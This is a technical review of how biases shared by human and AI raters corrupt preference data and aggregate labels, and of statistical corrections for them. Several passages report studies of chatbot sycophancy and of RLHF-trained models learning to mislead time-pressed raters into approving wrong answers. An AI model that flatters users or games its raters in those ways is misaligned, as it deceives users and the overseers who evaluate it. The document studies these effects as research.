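Here θ_k is the item's quality, x_k is a feature that should not count, and b_j is how much the rater adds for that feature. For length, let x be 1 for long answers and 0 for concise ones. Now choose any number c, add c · x_k to every quality and subtract c from every rater's bonus:

(θ_k + c · x_k) + (b_j − c) · x_k = θ_k + b_j · x_k

If θ and b change by equal and opposite amounts, their sum stays the same for every rater and every item. The ratings depend on θ and b only through this sum, whether raters report it with noise or choose between items according to the logistic curve.

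Suppose a concise answer has quality 1.0, a long answer has quality 0.6, and three raters have length bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three value the concise answer at 1.0, and they value the long one at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The researcher has to decide how much of the long answer's average value of 1.1 is quality. A common convention sets the average bonus to zero. The long answer then gets an estimated quality of 1.1 and the raters get estimated bonuses of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the long answer ranks first although its true quality is 0.4 lower than the concise answer's.

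To rank the answers correctly, the researcher would only need to know whether the average bonus is more than 0.1, but the ratings contain no information about that.

A prior that keeps the bonuses small, like the one in BARP, usually penalises the sum of their squares. That sum is 0.83 for the real bonuses and 0.08 for the wrong ones, so the prior favours the wrong solution. Rating more items does not help either. If 500 long answers average 0.5 higher than 500 concise ones, the raters may be adding 0.5 for length, or the long answers may really be better. Assuming that quality is unrelated to length would imply that the raters are adding the 0.5, but the ratings cannot confirm that assumption.

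### A distorted version of the truth

The same problem arises when raters sort items into categories. In the original three-rater calculation, raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time had agreement figures of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Suppose instead that all three see the same distorted version of the truth, which is wrong on a random 20% of items. They report this version correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors.

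The agreement figures are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, because the distorted label cancels out of the product of two ratings just as the true label did. Every pattern of three ratings also has the same frequency as before. The calculation therefore returns 90%, 80% and 70% again, but these are now the raters' accuracies relative to the distorted version. The first rater is really right after reporting a correct version faithfully or misreporting a wrong one:

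0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The other two raters' real accuracies are 0.68 and 0.62. When all three raters agree, the model assigns their label a 99% probability of being right, but the label is right only 79% of the time.

More generally, if the distorted version is wrong on a fraction δ of items, a rater with an apparent accuracy of p is really right with probability

½ + (1 − 2δ)(p − ½)

The ratings put no limit on δ. Even if we assume that the first rater does no worse than chance, an estimate of 90% is compatible with any real accuracy from 50% to 90%.

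### Why more raters do not help

Suppose raters score an answer with a shared bias of 0.5 and individual noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of n ratings is

√(0.5² + 1/n)

A researcher who estimates the uncertainty from the spread between raters sees only the noise, and so reports a standard error of 1/√n.

| Raters | Typical error | Reported standard error | How often the 95% interval contains the true value |
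|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 | Almost never |

The typical error never falls below 0.5, however many people rate the answer. But the reported uncertainty keeps shrinking as the number of raters grows, so it understates the error much more in a study with 100 raters than in a study with one.

If the shared error instead varies from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.5, any two raters' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Statisticians convert this into an effective number of independent raters:

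n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 raters the formula gives 4.8, and with more raters it approaches 1/ρ, or 5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence implies another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent models. The Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

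*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models comparing pairs of answers provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent models. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the errors the models shared.

Researchers can compute a correlation between errors only if they know which labels are errors. Kohli treated the majority vote of 100 people on each item as the right answer, so the effective number does not reflect any mistake that most people share with the models.

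Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show how repeated checks can lead to false certainty. In their model, reviewers approve a correct label with log-odds w and an incorrect one with log-odds −w + d, where d is the strength of a shared bias, such as a liking for long answers. If w is 1 and d is 2, both log-odds equal 1, so reviewers approve a label 73% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

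Suppose a researcher starts with a 70% chance that the label is right and collects ten reviews, seven of which approve it. If the researcher treats the reviews as independent evidence, the probability rises to 99%, and further reviews push it towards 100% even if the label is wrong.

Now suppose the researcher also allows a 30% chance that the bias is present. An approval rate of 73% eventually rules out a wrong label without the bias (27% approval) and a right label with it (95%). The remaining explanations are a right label without the bias and a wrong label with it, and more reviews do not change the odds between them. The probability that the label is right therefore settles at

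0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

For other values of w and d, the approval rates differ, so enough reviews would distinguish the two explanations, but only if w and d are known in advance, as Yang and colleagues assume.

### Biases that only some raters hold

A bias is easier to detect if some raters do not have it. Suppose five raters each report what they see correctly 90% of the time. The unbiased raters see the truth, and the biased ones see a version that is wrong on a random 20% of items. The agreement figure for two raters is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 0.8², or 0.64, for two raters who see the same version. For a biased and an unbiased rater it is 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.384, because the truth and the distorted version agree on 80% of items and disagree on 20%.

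Conditional independence would make each agreement figure the product of one number for each rater. For raters 1, 2, 4 and 5, this would mean

A₁₂ × A₄₅ = A₁₄ × A₂₅

where A₁₂ is the agreement figure for raters 1 and 2. Now let raters 4 and 5 be the biased ones. The left side is 0.64², or 0.41, and the right side is 0.384², or 0.15. With 1,000 items, sampling error in each agreement figure is only about 0.03, so the researcher would clearly see that the errors are not independent.

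If raters 1, 2 and 3 are biased instead of raters 4 and 5, every agreement figure stays the same, so the test shows that there are two groups but not which one is right. The table gives the accuracies that a Dawid-Skene model with symmetric errors would estimate from unlimited items.

| Biased raters out of five | Biased raters: estimated (real) accuracy | Unbiased raters: estimated (real) accuracy | Test detects dependence |
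|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% (74%) | 90% (90%) | No |
| 2 | 76% (74%) | 89% (90%) | Yes |
| 3 | 89% (74%) | 76% (90%) | Yes |
| 4 | 90% (74%) | 74% (90%) | No |
| 5 | 90% (74%) | – | No |

When one or two of the five raters are biased, the model correctly gives them less weight. When three or four are biased, it gives them more weight than the unbiased raters, who look unreliable because they disagree with the majority. With four biased raters, the test detects no problem, because the unbiased rater's disagreements look exactly like a careless rater's. When all five are biased, the only disagreement left is individual noise.

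*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar limit for labels that mark regions of an image. The paper's audit compares the labels with a trained model's predictions, so it underestimates a severe bias when the model has learned the biased labels. The proposed correction relies on finding a group of images labelled in a different style, and it can reproduce the bias if every group is biased.

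### Consensus about a culture

Anthropologists who question people about an unfamiliar culture know neither the right answers nor how much each person knows. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed estimating both together. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, developed the statistics for yes-or-no questions. Person i knows an answer with probability D_i, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. If guesses are equally likely to be yes or no, two people give the same answer to a fraction

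(D_i · D_j + 1) / 2

of the questions. Doubling this fraction and subtracting 1 leaves D_i · D_j, the same kind of product as in the three-rater calculation.

Batchelder and Romney calculated how many people a researcher needs to question. If average competence is 0.7, meaning people are right 85% of the time, nine people are enough to settle 95% of the questions with 99% confidence. At a competence of 0.5, it takes 23 people. When 41 students answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions, the method accurately reconstructed the known answers.

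The theory assumes that one set of right answers applies to everyone. That is reasonable when an anthropologist asks which foods people in a village consider suitable for a wedding, because their shared belief is what the anthropologist wants to learn. The method would also correctly identify the pasta raters' shared belief about the spoonful of salt, but this would not show that the belief is true of boiling water.

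Batchelder and Romney also suggest checking whether a single factor accounts for most of the agreement between people. When they divided the students into ten groups of four, eight groups showed a strong single factor. People from two cultures would probably produce a second factor, much as the two groups of raters above fail the independence test. But a false belief that everyone holds also produces a single factor, so the check can support the claim that people share beliefs but not that the beliefs are true.

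### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and none accurate enough to treat as the truth (a gold standard). They often use latent class models, which include the Dawid-Skene model. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) distinguishes the latent class, the hidden category that the model fits to the test results, from the true class.

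Spencer builds on Uebersax's 1988 result that the model's error rates cannot be higher than the real ones if two conditions hold. The tests must do no worse than chance at identifying the latent class, and the true class must affect the results only through the latent class. Each real error rate is then a weighted average of the model's error rate and a higher number. In the distorted-truth example, the first rater's real error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, while the model's is 10%.

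Spencer compares model estimates with known answers in two studies. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about poor grades, and researchers checked their answers against official records. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Test or question | Missed cases: model | Missed cases: real | False alarms: model | False alarms: real |
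|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9 | 33.6 | 12.9 | 40.1 |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8 | 37.5 | 13.3 | 36.0 |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2 | 24.9 | 31.2 | 53.7 |
| Ever received a D or F? | 2.1 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1 | 59.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2 | 25.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Eleven of the twelve estimates are too low, and the exception is small enough to be due to chance. Graduates who forgot or concealed a bad grade probably did so on more than one question, which made their wrong answers look reliable. Few graduates reported a bad grade they had never received, so there was little shared error of that kind for the model to miss.

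The hearing data come from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007). Pepe and Janes derived exact formulas for the three-test case and concluded that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

One response is to include dependence between the tests in the model. Albert and Dodd (2004) examined such models in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, they found that the estimated error rates depend on the form of dependence the researcher assumes, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the results which form is right. The three raters show why. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% with independent errors predict exactly the same ratings as accuracies of 74%, 68% and 62% with the dependence that a 20% distortion creates.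 A fourth test that shared the distortion would not separate these explanations.

### Models with a common confusion matrix

Some models seem to be an exception because they estimate the mistakes that raters have in common. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, start from evidence that such mistakes are widespread. In one image dataset, 61% of raters had mislabelled streets as "inside city", and in a music dataset 64% had mislabelled metal as rock. Their model gives each rater r an individual confusion matrix C_r and adds a matrix C_common for everyone:

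P(rater r gives label k) = ω · C_common(t, k) + (1 − ω) · C_r(t, k)

Here t is the true label, and ω is the chance that the rater uses the common matrix for this item. A neural network estimates ω from the item and the rater.

The model still relies on conditional independence. Raters can all have the same chance of mistaking a street for "inside city", but whether one rater makes this mistake on a given picture must not depend on whether the others do. Suppose there are two labels and each of three raters is wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, of items, and their disagreements on the rest are evidence of errors. If they are all wrong on the same 20%, they agree on every item. The best-fitting common confusion matrix then contains no errors, because independent errors at a rate of 20% would produce disagreement on 48% of items.

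Even when errors are independent, the labels for an item depend only on the weighted sum of the common and individual matrices. With ω = 0.5, an overall error rate of 25% could come from a common rate of 40% and an individual rate of 10%, or from rates of 30% and 20%. To address this, Chu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the matrices apart. Like setting the average length bonus to zero, this selects one solution without showing that it is correct.

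*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does allow raters to share errors. It collects scores from 11 to 20 language models and splits the variation they share into factors. One factor should be quality, and the others should be confounders such as length. For continuous scores, the factors are uniquely determined only if the models' sensitivities to them are orthogonal. For example, the products of each model's sensitivity to quality and its sensitivity to length must add up to zero across the models.

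In the simplest case, all the models' scores track quality equally closely and are equally noisy. Orthogonality then requires their length bonuses to sum to zero, the convention under which the long answer ranked first. Zhao and colleagues show that small departures from orthogonality do little harm, but bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are a large departure.

Zhao and colleagues also assume by default that quality is the factor that causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If length affected the scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality. Where this is a risk, they suggest, among other options, using a small set of items that people have rated.

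In tests on six datasets of numerical scores, CARE had the lowest error of the methods compared. On UltraFeedback, it reduced the error by 26.8% compared with majority vote and by 9% compared with a plain average. The results for preferences were less consistent. On the SHP dataset, one version of CARE was right 54.3% of the time and another 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for a plain average.

Zhao and colleagues measured most of these gains against human ratings, so the gains are evidence that CARE can reduce biases that language models share with one another but not with people. If people and models both overrate long answers, removing that bias would make CARE's scores look less accurate when compared with human ratings.

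## Shared biases measured in human preference data

Researchers cannot detect a bias that every rater shares from the ratings alone. To measure it, they must compare the ratings with an independent standard, such as the true ages of the faces. The result is usually an average, which doesn't show how many raters have the bias. Suppose raters wrongly approve long answers, on average, 10 percentage points more often than short ones. Every rater may have a 10-point bias, or a third of them may have a 30-point bias and the rest none. In the second case, the biased raters disagree with the others in a regular pattern that a rater model can detect. Distinguishing the two cases requires results for individual raters, which few studies report.

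### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write in different styles, including a cautious and an assertive one. Raters recruited through the website Prolific were told to look facts up, and they marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers then checked about 300 of these answers themselves as a standard for comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

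| Style | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Raters found more than half as many errors as Hosking and colleagues did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers checked roughly 50 to 60 answers per style, so each of their figures is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The gap between the raters' and researchers' figures was 17 points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, about twice the standard error of that difference. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

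These results show an average tendency. The researchers combined the raters' marks on each answer by taking the most common one, which can exaggerate individual raters' failings. If each rater has a 40% chance of spotting an error, the majority will usually miss it.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, the same team found that raters' general impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its accuracy. Raters marked an answer as less factual when it addressed a different question from the one asked, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

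### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

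In the Bradley-Terry model, a rise in the probability of being preferred from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24, compared with 1.5 for length in the pasta example. But with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a bonus of 0.24 would still multiply the odds of an answer by about 11 at the optimum. The regression had no independent measure of which answer was better, so it could not show how often raters preferred the agreeing answer when it was the worse one.

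Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, five raters chose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive answer, selected from 4,096 attempts, that agreed with the user. Raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the false beliefs and could not look anything up, so the test measures how well a persuasive falsehood deceives someone who does not already believe it, not how much people like being agreed with.

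Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets and separating cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. A language model graded the validity of each claim and scored each answer's agreement with the user from 0 to 6. When it judged whether agreement was inappropriate, it matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

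| Dataset | Pairs | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally agreeable in many pairs. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who is right.

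The figures in the last column range from +23.4 to −2.3, which suggests that raters' average liking for agreement depends on who is choosing and how. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF workers chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. However, the datasets contain different questions and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters.

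Experiments that directly vary flattery give clearer evidence of its effect on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattering answers about a personal conflict raised the quality rating by 0.375 points, with a standard error of 0.093. They also raised trust in the system's performance by 0.29 points and people's belief that they were in the right by 1.08 points. People's willingness to repair the relationship fell by 0.53 points.

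The researchers tested whether characteristics such as conscientiousness or attitudes to AI changed the effect on rated quality. None reliably did after correction for multiple tests. This is consistent with a widespread liking for flattery, but such tests can easily miss moderate differences between people. The study also had no independent measure of answer quality, so some participants may have given higher ratings because they sincerely valued the support.

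### Raters' errors after training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters' errors against known answers. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. For each task, raters evaluated outputs on 250 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced each output. Raters had three minutes for each passage and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers about the passages, and an average of 34 tests per program determined whether it worked.

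| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs approved | Raters who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. Raters approved well over half of the trained models' wrong answers to questions about passages.

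The last column provides rare evidence about individual readers, but it cannot show whether all of them shared the bias. If the 35 readers divided the work evenly, each judged only about seven answers from each version. With so few answers, even if training raised every reader's error rate by the same 15.6 points, only about two-thirds of them would show an increase, because of chance. The observed 71% is therefore consistent with a bias shared by all the readers or only some of them.

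Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

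This replication counts against the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is much weaker evidence about the raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The original raters had the passage and still approved most of the wrong answers. Their errors are good evidence of how people judge persuasive falsehoods under time pressure, even if normal training produces fewer such falsehoods.

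### Biases that come from the reward model

A reward model can be biased even if its raters were not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to increase one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three raters compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs, and a majority vote determined which version was preferred. The researchers also scored the pairs with reward models trained on a public collection of preference data.

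On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the raters' choices. Noise in the raters' choices would pull a correlation towards zero but would not normally reverse its sign, so the models were not simply reproducing a preference that these raters had.

The training data suggest how this can happen. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Suppose they cared only about accuracy, and the answer with jargon was more accurate in 54.4% of those pairs. A reward model that cannot check accuracy would then learn to give jargon a bonus of about 0.18. Better modelling of the raters would not remove this bonus, because all the labels would be correct.

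How often a reward model favours a feature is also a poor measure of how strongly the raters favoured it, and would make the bonus for jargon look larger than it is. If two answers differ only in jargon, the reward model always gives the one with jargon a higher score, however small the bonus. Raters with the same bonus of 0.18 would choose that answer only 54.4% of the time.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. This may not be a bias, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, and found that reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and that their choices often differed from the raters'. The rewriting added mostly padding, however, so raters who disliked it might still overvalue length in ordinary answers.

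Raters chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The raters were reading praise for someone else's question, which may explain why they liked it less than people who received flattering advice themselves. The study's only standard was the majority vote of three raters, so it cannot detect a bias that those raters shared.

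### Recruitment, instructions and interface

The way a dataset's compilers organise the work, including the instructions they write, can give a shared bias to raters who would judge differently on their own. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to check each answer for a list of errors before giving an overall score, and asked another group for only the overall score. Almost every type of error on the list correlated more strongly with the first group's overall scores. A checklist can therefore change what a whole group of raters rewards, whether or not the change is an improvement.

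Recruitment can exclude the people whose disagreement would have exposed a bias. In their review of data labelling, Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, so they cannot do most labelling tasks. The review also cites evidence that people from a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depictions representative. If a company recruits only outsiders, their labels may agree closely and not reveal that the views of people from the region are missing.

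The interface can have a similar effect if it suggests a label for raters to confirm. Munir and colleagues found that raters are more likely to accept a plausible machine suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it. Suppose 11 raters working without suggestions each make independent errors on 15% of items. Their majority label is wrong on about 0.3% of items. If the software instead suggests a label that is wrong on 20% of items, and raters accept every correct suggestion but independently reject only 40% of the wrong ones, each rater's error rate falls to 12%. The majority's error rate rises to about 15%, because the raters' errors now fall on the same items.

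### A proposed audit of raters' state

Working conditions might also change a rater's preferences from day to day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained distress may start to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Raters at one company often have similar workloads and see similar disturbing material, so their preferences could shift in the same direction.

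If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and that state raises their chance of choosing the reassuring answer by δ, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score gap rises by 0.12. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ for preference labels.

The paper proposes an audit but reports no test on raters. Its evidence of distress comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, rather than from people comparing chatbot answers. The most direct of its five predictions is that raters prefer reassurance more as their cumulative exposure to such material grows. Testing this would require records of individual raters over time, which AI companies generally do not publish.

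Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training. They will check whether their measures of reassuring language are reliable and can detect differences between prompts and between versions. Even a positive result would not show that raters' distress had caused the differences. To test that, they suggest controlled studies comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

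## Correcting shared bias with information from outside the ratings

A single measurement from outside the ratings can reveal a bias that thousands of raters share. In the earlier example, three raters valued a long answer at 1.1 on average, and their ratings could not show how much of that was a bonus for length. If a researcher establishes independently that the answer's quality is 0.6 on the same scale, the average bonus must be 0.5. The researcher can then subtract 0.5 from the value of every other long answer, assuming the raters add the same bonus each time.

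### Items with known answers

More often, researchers know which of two answers is better but not by how much. The concise answer in the example has a value of 1.0, so knowing that it is better shows only that the average bonus is more than 0.1. Pairs of equally good answers are more informative. If raters choose the longer one 62% of the time, the logistic curve gives a length bonus of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.

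Companies also mix items with known answers into ordinary work to find careless raters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these items, called golden questions, need nearly certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. They tested this with 90 raters from Prolific, comparing golden questions of this kind with items that explicitly told raters what to do, such as to select the first option. For each type, they compared accuracy on the remaining work between raters who got every test item right and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger with golden questions.

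Liu and colleagues also analyse a bonus for raters who pass the test. With more golden questions, a rater can safely aim closer to the pass mark, which saves effort. The variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. If the rater's effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only 2.4.

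These golden questions can expose carelessness but not a shared bias, because their answers come from a reward model. Liu and colleagues select the pairs about which the model is most confident. On most of their six datasets, the model agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. But if the raters and the reward model both overvalue length, some of the model's answers will be wrong, and a rater who answers those questions correctly will lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could screen the questions, which helps if the experts do not have the same bias. It is safer to get the answers from a test or measurement than from opinion, for example by running a program or reading a thermometer.

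### Correcting an average with trusted labels

When nobody can measure the right answer, researchers can pay more reliable people to label a small sample. They then use the gap between the two sets of labels to correct the rest:

corrected average = ordinary average over all items + average of (trusted label − ordinary label) over the checked items

Suppose ordinary raters choose the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. Ordinary raters and experts then both label another 200 pairs from the same source, and the ordinary raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the experts 45%. The experts' rate is 15 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 62 − 15 = 47%.

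The expert labels alone would have given 45%. Ordinary labels improve on that only as far as they track the expert ones, so statisticians give them an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = trusted average + λ · (ordinary average over all items − ordinary average over checked items)

Setting λ to 0 uses the expert labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. If experts and ordinary raters agree on 150 of the 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points with the expert labels alone and 3.4 points with the full correction. The best weight, about 0.53, reduces it to 3.0 points, a reduction that would otherwise require nearly 80 more expert labels. This approach is called prediction-powered inference. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for the version they use in training, the number of trusted labels limits how low the variance can go while the estimate stays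 unbiased. In the example, a million more ordinary labels would leave the standard error at about 3 points.

The correction removes only the difference between the two groups. If the right figure is 35% and the experts' own bias toward length adds 10 points, the corrected figure will be about 45%, and neither set of labels will show the error.

The items that experts check must also resemble the rest of the data. Suppose the ordinary raters' bias is 5 points on factual questions and 25 points on requests for advice, and the data contain equal numbers of both, so the average bias is 15 points. Experts may find factual questions easier to check. If these make up 90% of their sample, the measured gap is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 points. The corrected figure is then 55% instead of 47%, and the longer answers wrongly come out ahead. Weighting the two kinds of question by their share of the full data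 fixes this, provided that someone recorded each question's kind and the experts checked enough of both.

### Trusted labels in training

Frankel and colleagues apply the same correction to training language models and reward models. Their abundant labels come from an AI model and their trusted labels from people. At each training step, they compare the model updates that the two kinds of label would produce on the same items, and use the difference to correct the update from the AI labels.

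They also allow some bias to remain. If B is the bias of the cheap labels and S/n is the variance floor, the best fraction of the bias to remove is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

In the earlier example, with a 15-point bias and 200 expert labels, a is 96%. If the bias were only 2 points, a would be 31%. The typical error would be 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the best unbiased estimate, because a few noisy trusted labels add more error than a small bias does. In practice B is unknown, so ABC-Align adjusts the fraction during training.

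In one test, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with human labels on 5% of the pairs and AI labels on the rest. They used four AI labellers of different quality. The table shows the percentage of new pairs on which the reward model agreed with people.

| AI labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
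| 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Pooling the labels without correction hurt performance when the AI labeller was poor, and both corrections avoided this. In the last row, the AI labeller agrees with people only half the time, so its labels should contain almost no information about their preferences, yet ABC-Align gained five points from them. Some of the gain in the other rows may therefore also come from a side effect on training rather than from the information in the labels.

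These results concern AI labels that differ from human ones. If people and AI share a preference for longer responses, the correction would not remove it. The formulas would work equally well with experts as the trusted group and ordinary raters as the cheap one, but Frankel and colleagues did not test that.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a looser use of trusted labels. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs that people have labelled and shows them as examples to several language models, which then judge the new pair. This method doesn't require estimating a gap, so it also gives no estimate of how much bias remains.

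### Surprisingly popular answers

Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by asking raters what other people will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. Suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" when asked whether a spoonful of salt cancels the effect of altitude, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the votes when the prediction was 25%, so the method selects "no" even though the majority said "yes".

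To see why this can work, imagine two possible worlds. In the world where salt works, 90% of people would say "yes". In the world where it doesn't, 60% still would, because the idea sounds plausible. Raters know these two percentages but not which world they live in, and before consulting their own evidence they give odds of 4 to 3 that salt works. By Bayes' rule, a rater whose evidence points to "yes" gives salt a probability of

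(4 × 0.9) / (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) = 2/3

This rater predicts that ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80% will say "yes". A rater whose evidence points to "no" gives salt a probability of ¼ and predicts 67.5%. In the real world, where salt doesn't work, the average prediction is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5 = 75%. Every prediction lies between 60% and 90% because every rater gives both worlds some chance. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, at one end of the range, so the true answer always gets more votes than predicted.

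Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough ideal raters, the method finds the best answer the evidence allows. Ideal raters have evidence that is independent given the truth, and they know how votes would divide in each possible world. Prelec and colleagues also show that votes and confidence levels alone are not enough to determine the correct answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence levels.

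Real predictions are less exact. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites evidence that people who give an answer expect others to give it too, as the raters in the example do. The method would fail if this tendency were extreme. If "yes" voters predicted 100% and "no" voters predicted 0%, the average prediction would equal the vote, and neither answer would be more popular than predicted. The method also fails if every rater believes in the salt and expects everyone else to. But it can correct a bias that all raters share, as long as their votes still depend partly on the truth.

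Prelec and colleagues found such a bias among art professionals, who judged whether modern artworks cost more than $30,000. Each professional allowed for the fact that most art is cheap, so the vote counted that same knowledge many times. The average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, but the majority had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method removed the bias by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

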